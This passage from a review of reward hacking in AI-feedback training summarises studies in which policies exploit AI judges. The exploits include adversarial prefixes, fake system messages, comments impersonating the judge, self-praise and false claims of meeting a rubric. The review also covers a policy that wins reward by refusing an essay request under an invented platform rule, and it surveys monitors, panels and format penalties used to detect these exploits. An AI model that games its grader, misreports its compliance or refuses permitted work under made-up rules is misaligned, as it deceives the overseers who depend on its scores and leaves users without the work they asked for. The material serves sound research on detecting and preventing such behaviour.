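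The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. It first exploited the pattern with the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern it produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, the pattern it exploited first was highest on neither factor.

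Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate on a broader measure, which is how often each ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. In the runs with the four main judges, exposure did so 97.4% of the time and the false-positive rate alone did so 93.7% of the time. Many patterns have a false-positive rate of zero, which is enough to rule them out. Ranking by the judge's ordinary accuracy did worse than guessing, at 37.9%.

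The 12 runs shared three starting policies, and about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were seeded. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with new starting policies and only two seeded patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more frequent and the other was more often accepted. The table gives one run for each pair.

| Pattern | Rate in the policy's answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
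|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefix | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Assertion of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, at step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Assertion of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure correctly identified the first pattern in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have identified the wrong pattern in four runs, and frequency alone would have done so in the other two.

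Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the number of steps before it began was about 280 divided by the exposure, as expected if a pattern takes over after being rewarded a roughly fixed number of times. In the six later runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than this but still within the predicted ranges.

The same calculation explains the result that Huang and colleagues left unexplained. Their fine-tuned judge accepted the exact string "{" on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%, a much wider gap than in their averages over many empty-symbol strings. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in any of the main runs. The original judge's highest exposure passed that level with only one of the three starting policies, and only that policy exploited the original judge. All three exploited the fine-tuned judge, although it was more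 accurate.

### Why only hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard set of problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and an easy set, which it had solved in five to seven. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. With the four main judges, they ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, and in 7 pairs the policy exploited the judge in just the hard-problem run.

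The GRPO advantage explains why. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, giving each accepted answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The group average is q and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so each accepted answer has the advantage

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An accepted answer has an advantage of 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight answers, and 0.72 if it accepts five. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard set as on the easy set.

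Because rejected attempts also count against a pattern, its average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. When the judge accepts 65% of all answers, a string that it accepts 61% of the time becomes less common. On the easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become more common. The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap, but the formula predicts a gap in this direction.

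A policy is therefore most likely to find a loophole on prompts where it has the fewest legitimate ways to earn reward. An audit that averages over easy and hard prompts can miss this.

### Blocking one pattern

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier ones with a rule that rejected one of the 14 patterns regardless of the judge's verdict and left every other answer to the judge. The rule was in effect a format check against a single known exploit. Before training, they recorded which pattern they expected the policy to exploit instead.

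The policy exploited the judge in all four runs. In two, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which an ordinary audit would have flagged as the most dangerous. This did not prevent exploitation, because the policy again used the pattern it had exploited in the original run, which the rule did not block. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy switched to a different one, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

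Ranking patterns by exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while ranking them by false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In the fourth run, a fake system message ranked highest by exposure, but the policy exploited adversarial prefixes, which ranked third. The judge accepted the fake system message on 30% of problems and accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the message had almost no advantage over an average answer.

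The result comes from only four runs, which Lyu and colleagues selected because the two predictions differed, but it is consistent with the mechanism. In the penalty condition, a narrow rule has a detection rate of 1 for one exploit and 0 for the rest, and it doesn't change the judge's scores for the rest. If the next exploit has nearly the same exposure, the rule delays reward hacking only briefly.

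A broader rule that required a filled answer box would have rejected all 14 patterns, because none of them includes one. However, a policy could learn to write "True" inside a box, which would pass the gate, and the judge would still receive the same string. Requiring a whole number in the box would stop that too, and the rule would suit these problems because they all had whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues tested neither rule, and summaries and advice have no format this strict.

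### Repairing the judge

Developers can also retrain the judge. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, labeled as wrong answers, to a judge's training data. Their two retrained judges accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the near-empty strings on average, although the added data contained none of those strings.

That test used a fixed list of strings, and a new search can find others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers retrained judges on strings known to fool them. Retraining cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining held up better than blocking a single pattern did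 in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but it still left loopholes that a policy could exploit if it reached them.

The most robust judge was xVerify, a model with half a billion parameters built to compare an answer with a reference. It accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it in six runs. Huang and colleagues had a similar result with a larger version, whose rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, which Huang and colleagues suggest leaves less text for an exploit to influence. But it needs a correct answer to compare with, which most chatbot tasks lack.

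Newer general-purpose judges have fewer exploitable flaws, but a single flaw can be enough for reward hacking. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 strings, "{", but did so on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems, and they did not train against it because even the highest exposure would have been below 0.17.

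### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other seeded pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. As the first exploit becomes more common in the groups, the average reward rises toward the judge's acceptance rate for that exploit. Another pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. The false-positive rate predicts the first exploit less well than exposure does, but it matters more for the second, provided the policy still produces the pattern.

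Seeding limits how far these results generalize. Without it, total exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every pattern, and the three unseeded control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The runs show which of several available exploits a small policy adopts first, but not how a policy comes to produce an exploit. A larger policy may also invent patterns outside the 14, and an audit cannot assign exposures to unlisted patterns.

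All the problems were mathematical, so the judge could be given a reference answer and a program could determine the correct verdict. The closest equivalent for an open-ended task would be to sample answers from the policy, have a stronger judge or a person pick out bad ones that score well, and count how often each kind appears. The all-purpose bicycle reply would be harder to count than a lone bracket, because no simple detector can distinguish it from honest but vague advice.

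## Training runs checked against an independent measure

Lyu and colleagues could tell when exploitation began because they had an independent measure of correctness. Checking a training run against such a measure is the most direct way to observe reward hacking. Researchers train the policy on the AI judge's score alone and regularly grade its answers with the independent measure too. If the judge's score keeps rising while the independent measure stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

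In mathematics, researchers can check a training run against known answers. For open-ended tasks they usually rely on a stronger AI judge, which gives weaker evidence because it may make some of the same mistakes as the judge used in training.

### Google DeepMind's baseline

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. The same would happen if developers used each generation of models to train the next.

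In the plain RLAIF baseline, the policy reasoned in private and then wrote out a solution. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled eight verdicts for each solution and used the share that were favorable as the reward, so six favorable verdicts gave a reward of 0.75.

They tracked accuracy against the reference answers and also the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the truth. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance:

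MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 3 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.66 and the MCC is 0.77. If the judge later accepts 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.92 and the MCC falls to 0.29, although the policy still solves 70 problems. The judge's accuracy falls less sharply, from 90% to 74%, which is close to the 70% it would get by accepting every answer.

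In the baseline run, the reward rose while the MCC steadily fell. Accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The policy had started to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the policy's steps.

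All of this happened with a format gate in place. An answer without a valid reasoning section received a reward of −1 instead of the judge's reward, and an answer without a boxed final result also received a fixed negative reward. The impersonating answers earned high rewards, so they must have passed both checks. In the penalty condition described earlier, the detection rate for this exploit was close to zero, because a fake comment from the judge can appear in a well-formed solution as easily as any other sentence. Kenton and colleagues did not run the baseline without the gate, so the gate's effect on malformed output is unknown. They tried a stricter step-by-step format, but it made the results worse.

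Reward hacking also carried over to new problems. The gap between training and validation reward was much smaller when the AI judge supplied the reward than when known answers did. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) draws a similar distinction, in which a hack spreads beyond the training set if it is tied to a form of answer but not if it is tied to one answer.

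### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides. The same model plays both roles, with different prompts. The critic's reward is 1 − r, where r is the solver's reward, so the critic gets a higher reward by exposing errors the judge would otherwise miss.

With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. A policy rewarded with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that policy. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but late in training it no longer showed the baseline's other hacking behaviors.

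Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell in the baseline, and this difference matters more than the higher peak. The researchers located the baseline's peak using the reference answers. A developer training on summaries or advice would not have such answers and could easily train past the peak without noticing.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, which differed in word limit or prompt, and includes only one run with true answers as the reward. The reported 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is overstated, as the researchers acknowledge, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline learning rate and only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it is a less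 plausible explanation for the higher peak.

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every prompt. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess in proportion to its length. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic began using bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The word limit is a format penalty, and it worked because the exploit was length, which code can count. However, it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error in full. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training probably leads to gaming the judge by default.

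Rewards influenced the critic more than instructions did. By late in training, a critic told to confirm correct solutions rarely conceded and behaved just like one told to attack.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. One critique made the judge's verdicts more stable. Adding a rebuttal helped further, and accuracy then nearly matched that of the one-critique debate under the normal judge. However, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations, neither of which would have been visible from accuracy alone.

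### Small models and known answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using 12 pairings of small open models as policy and judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, while accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In one pairing, of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

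The exploits here were fluent but wrong solutions. In one, the policy correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted this solution, and no general-purpose format check could catch the error.

Accuracy on the training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings checked, Wang traced most of the rise to sharpening, in which training makes the policy pick its most probable words more consistently without teaching it anything new. In one pairing, accuracy with random sampling rose by 23 points in 50 steps. When the policy always chose the most probable word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Researchers who look only at sampled answers can therefore mistake sharpening for real learning.

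Wang also repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the judges' scores caused its lack of progress under the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Its flat accuracy under the judges is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking, since it might not have improved much under any reward in a run that short.

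According to Kenton and colleagues, reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang's results suggest that the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also matters. Judges that were better at this before training were eventually fooled on a smaller share of wrong answers. But in one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner. The study had only 12 pairings, and most judges were at least as large as the policy, so it cannot settle which factor matters more.

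### The size of the gradient

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of reward hacking inside the training process. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its norm, or size, measures how steep that rise is. The researchers argue that hacked rewards often sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change in an answer, such as odd formatting, greatly changes its score.

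Small Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K with a judge that could see the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without any restraint, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy was adding excess brackets and new HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began.

Their remedy, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective, which steers training toward flatter regions. The table shows accuracy on the test problems after training with the AI judge.

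| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The smaller model's results are averages over three runs, while the larger model's come from one run each. A validator could also catch stray tags and brackets, but Ackermann and colleagues did not test one. They warn that a proxy could have a flat but wrong peak, where the gradient norm would be falsely reassuring.

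In a program-checked version with separate rewards for format and correctness, the smaller unregularized policy followed the format slightly better than the regularized one but was less accurate (52.1% against 56.2%). The researchers call this excessive focus on the easier reward a kind of reward hacking, even though neither reward could be hacked on its own.

### Planted biases

Without known answers, it is hard to tell how much of a judge's score is undeserved. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by deliberately adding an error to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric and another checks only for a chosen feature. The model is trained on the rubric score plus 0.5 if the feature is present, but the researchers record the two parts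 separately.

The researchers planted four biases, toward specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and, separately, on a health dataset. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the favored feature had both passed set thresholds.

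| Planted bias | Onset, instruction following | Onset, health |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | None | Step 68 |
| Specific words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Particular structure | Step 301 | None |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy generally exploited features sooner if they tended to accompany good answers early in training. Self-praise was at first more common in poor answers, so the rubric score discouraged it. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature in the two runs without hacking, which would fit the idea that hacking depends on how often the policy produces the feature.

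The bias toward a particular structure also spread unusually slowly after its onset. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the structure 66% of the time and each other feature at least 95%. A small policy may therefore be slow to exploit a judge's preference for a strict format because the format is hard to write.

Reward hacking lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after training with a planted bias toward self-praise. Training without the bias raised the score to 47.4. A benchmark graded by an AI judge could miss such damage. After instruction-following training, the model trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, against 33.3 for the model trained without it. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the hacked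 model scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5.

The researchers also built an AI agent to find when the hacking began from training logs, without access to the separate scores. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read answers one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Comparing early and late answers makes shortcuts such as a favored word easier to see. However, each run had only one planted bias, and any natural bias in the rubric judge would have raised both recorded scores without widening the gap between them.

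### A panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied natural errors instead. At the company Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the answers against the same rubrics but had no part in training. (*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, with a single stronger judge from another model family.)

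The exploitation rate, calculated every 25 steps, is the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected, weighted by importance. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The rise in the share of new credits that were wrong is more informative than its level, because many were already wrong at the first check, and some of these were probably ordinary grading errors. The share can also rise because real improvement slows, leaving errors as a larger part of the new credits. But a separate test supports the conclusion that quality suffered. With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still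 improving at the end.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a loosely related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. All three kinds of error concern meaning, which a parser or schema check cannot assess.

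Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the peak without a panel. They give the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and measure the probability the same policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it. In each of the four main runs, the narrowing closely tracked the panel's scores, and the measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judges' scores rose until the end of the run or close to it, so they did not show when to stop training.

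Even with the strong judge, the policy in the medical run gamed the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's completeness had risen by 1.07, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material. A more accurate judge of the same criteria would still have rewarded it.

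### Claims of compliance

A policy sometimes earns credit by stating that it has met the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based training on science questions. In the first, the model imitated complete answers written by a stronger teacher that could see the rubric. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities.

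After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of answers from the first model and 1.7% from the second. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The first model's answer described a derivation without giving it, and included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer a perfect 1.0 and gave the second model's answer, which contained formulas, 0.648.

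The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, instructing it not to give credit for such claims alone. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This test doesn't require a stronger judge, but someone must already know which trick to look for.

The researchers suspect that the teacher, which was told to maximize the rubric score, had included claims of compliance in its answers, and that reinforcement learning amplified them. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy learned to write outlines that earned credit but lacked the required content.

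### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Most of these open-ended studies depend on the stronger judge being harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which it was not. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning to reason first. The researchers then trained policies against each of these smaller judges and had the gold judge grade the results.

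Policies learned to hack the non-reasoning judges at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They eventually earned close to the maximum score from these judges while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored increasingly well with the gold judge, improving rapidly after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, so these runs were successful by the usual test.

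When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, a policy model based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then announced the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a rule prohibiting the request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter it, but this did not work.

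The strategy also inflated scores from a different judge model. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The gold judge may have been a poor check partly because the training judge was trained on its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit one might exploit the other in the same way. Training with reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, which the gold judge detected. However, the link between the two judges cannot fully explain the result with GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

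Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on GSM8K, with their reasoning suppressed. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* finds that a jury keeps the blind spots its members share.

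A falling score from a stronger judge is therefore better evidence for hacking than a rising score is against it. Checks against known answers are much harder to game, but they work only for tasks that have such answers and usually cover only the final result. For other tasks, people need to read samples of the model's answers, especially after a sudden jump in the score.

### Symptoms and other explanations

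Each of the symptoms below can also have an innocent cause, so a single one is seldom conclusive.

| What to measure | What reward hacking looks like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score and accuracy on known answers | The score rises while accuracy stalls or falls | A test set too small to show a gain, or a policy that would not improve even with true answers as the reward |
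| Judge's agreement with known answers (MCC) | It falls during training | Honest mistakes that become subtler as the policy improves |
| Training judge against a stronger judge or panel | The stronger judge rejects a growing share of newly credited criteria | Slower real improvement, which leaves ordinary grading errors as a larger share |
| Preference with and without the rubric | Judges prefer the trained policy only when they use the rubric | A preference for short answers among judges without the rubric |
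| Claims of correctness, self-praise or comments posing as the judge's | They spread, and the score drops when a judge ignores them | Harmless phrases copied from example answers, in which case regrading changes little |
| Length of the judge's replies | They shrink and repeat the answer's own claims | Clearer answers that need less checking |
| Gradient norm | It rises as the judge's score jumps | A change in training settings, such as the resets of the KL penalty that caused temporary spikes for Ackermann and colleagues |
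| Gap between answers written with and without the rubric | It stops narrowing while the judge's score still rises | A policy that has already learned what it can from the rubric |

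## Experiments with fixed format checks and penalties

Many of the exploits described so far were well formed, which is evidence against format checks as a defense but not a test of them. Testing them properly requires training the same policy twice, with and without the check, and grading both versions with an independent measure. Few published experiments do all of this, and those that come closest mostly use fixed checks, whose rules and weights stay the same throughout training.

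### Rewards that ignore format

If a reward does not account for format, a policy may write answers that a grading program cannot read. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat, and compared several reward sources. Three were ready-made reward models with no explicit format rule. A program then graded the trained models' mathematics against known answers. The table gives the percentages for Qwen3-8B.

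| Reward used in training | GSM8K | Hendrycks-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.99 | 19.80 |
| Skywork reward model, Llama version | 0.00 | 35.80 |
| Skywork reward model, Qwen version | 0.00 | 67.00 |
| Seed-X reward model | 0.00 | 72.60 |
| GPT-5 as AI judge | 91.96 | 56.20 |
| Task-specific rules, such as matching the known number | 95.30 | 53.80 |

All three policies trained on reward models scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, because they used the wrong answer format. They could still calculate, since their scores on the harder Hendrycks-Math problems rose. Much of the gain under the task-specific rules probably also came from better formatting, because school arithmetic is easy for a model of this size.

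The grading was independent of the reward models, so this is good evidence that a reward that ignores format can make answers unusable. It is weaker evidence for adding a format check, because Feng and colleagues compared whole reward systems, and the task-specific rules also used the correct answer, which a format check does not. When GPT-5's score was the entire reward, the policy reached 92% on GSM8K, so a capable judge may teach the expected format without a separate rule.

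For Llama-3.1-8B, even training on the task-specific rules lowered the GSM8K score, from 60.5% to 42.4%, though training on the reward models lowered it further, to between 1.2% and 16.2%. A reward that requires a correct and readable number therefore did not guarantee improvement while the policy was also learning several other tasks. The policy scored highest, at 73.6%, with the researchers' own system, in which an AI agent picks a suitable reward model for each prompt or writes a program to check the answer.

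### A gate on missing files

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested a format gate more directly. They built DEAL, a collection of office and research tasks in which an agent has to deliver files, such as a formatted workbook based on retention spreadsheets or a table of experimental results. A program first checks that the required files exist and have valid formats, and a submission that fails gets zero. An AI model playing the user then scores the remaining submissions from 0 to 1 against a rubric.

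Tan and colleagues included the gate to prevent reward hacking. When they trained without it, the training reward collapsed after step 40.

The comparison is valuable because it isolates the gate and uses AI feedback, but it covers one model and tracks only the training reward and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. Neither is an independent measure of quality. DEAL has 200 held-out tasks in each of its two domains, and scores on those tasks with and without the gate would have been more informative. Reward hacking also normally makes the training score rise, so a collapse is at least as consistent with training that became unstable.

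There is still good reason to expect this gate to help. Under the penalty condition worked out earlier, a check is useful if it fails many exploiting answers and few honest ones. An agent that only describes a workbook has not done the task and fails the check, while an honest attempt usually produces the file and passes. The check cannot detect invented figures in a valid workbook, so the AI user would have to catch those.

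### Penalties for skipped reasoning

Checking the layout of a model's reasoning is harder. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained models on multiple-choice medical questions, and a program checked the chosen letter against the answer key. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The researchers wanted to stop models from answering without reasoning and from reasoning step by step outside the tags. In an example of the first habit, about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the space for reasoning contained only the statement that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment.

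Their basic reward depends on both the answer and its format.

| Chosen answer | Format | Basic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | +1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Right | Wrong | Not defined |

Bin Tarek and Beheshti want to discourage a policy from picking the right letter without reasoning, but their formula doesn't specify a reward for that case. Their description of the reward mentions +1 for a correct answer, which would make the format irrelevant to the basic reward whenever the answer is right. If the program gave 0 instead, the same reply would earn no more than a wrong answer with proper reasoning. Anyone who reuses the formula has to choose a value, and the choice changes what the policy learns. Another design rewards a correct answer only if the format is also right, instead of rewarding format separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide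 to this kind of training, also distinguishes these two approaches.

Two penalties supplement the basic reward:

total reward = w₁ × basic reward − w₂ × early-answer penalty − w₃ × structure penalty

For the early-answer penalty, a small language model converts the reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares this embedding with those of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. The structure penalty is a fixed amount applied when a response has too many words before the opening reasoning tag.

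Suppose all three weights are 1, the right answer gets +1 despite its format, and the similarity is 0.8. The reply without reasoning then scores 0.2, more than the 0 for a carefully reasoned wrong answer. The early-answer penalty may also flag legitimate reasoning, because the list includes "We can conclude the answer is", a natural way to end a chain of reasoning. Padding the reasoning might help a policy avoid this penalty, since the program compares the phrases with the reasoning as a whole. The structure penalty counts only words before the opening tag, so it misses any reasoning after the closing tag.

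Bin Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. The answer key provides an objective measure of accuracy. The penalties target formatting almost directly, so better formatting mainly shows that the policy learned the rules. The researchers also used human and AI judges to assess the responses, but agreement between the judges was weak. It is therefore less certain that reward hacking decreased than that formatting improved.

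### Exploits that code can count

Penalties have a firmer basis when a model exploits the reward by overproducing something that code can count. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from a model that transcribes document pages. Its formatting tests measure only recall, the share of the page's formatting that also appears in the transcript, so a model could raise its score by styling every line. A penalty for formatting that is not on the page removes that advantage, and a program can apply it by comparing the transcript with the page.

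Twelve of the reward's 34 components are penalties. Before training, the developers tested every component on constructed answers and found that a component with nothing to compare must return zero. When such components returned a fixed middle score, an empty answer could receive a quarter of the summed score. Such tests need no policy or training run, and they would also have exposed the undefined case in the medical reward.

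Rewarding a countable feature can also create an exploit. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), which used program-checked rewards, included a reward term for longer reasoning. In some runs, this term led the policy to behavior that still maximized the reward but made training collapse and never recover. The researchers switched to partial rewards at set length thresholds and gave zero for more than five consecutive line breaks. The line-break rule catches one kind of filler, but a policy could still pad its reasoning with repeated sentences.

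These are developers' explanations of their own reward designs, not controlled comparisons of final quality, but they show why a penalty should be as specific as the defect it corrects. The transcript penalty is based on the actual page, so it can distinguish excessive formatting from formatting that belongs there, whereas a general rule against bold text would penalize both.

### A format penalty that increased copying

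The clearest evidence that a format penalty can backfire comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using passages that a search system found. Developers often evaluate such answers with reference-free judges, which compare an answer with the passages but not with a known correct answer. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models on lexical proxies for these judges' criteria. Lexical proxies are measures that take little compute and are based on the words themselves, for example how many of an answer's words also occur in the passages.

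These runs are not strictly RLAIF, because no AI judge supplied the reward. They are still relevant because the proxies stand in for an AI judge's criteria, and because Nagori tested the format penalty in a controlled experiment.

The experiment used a two-by-two design, testing two measures in all four on/off combinations. One was a saturating format penalty, which grows with the violation only up to a limit. The other was cleaning, a general term for removing unwanted text from an answer. Nagori used six matched random seeds to reduce the risk that chance differences between runs would distort the comparison. The verbatim copy rate was 0.99 with the format penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone.

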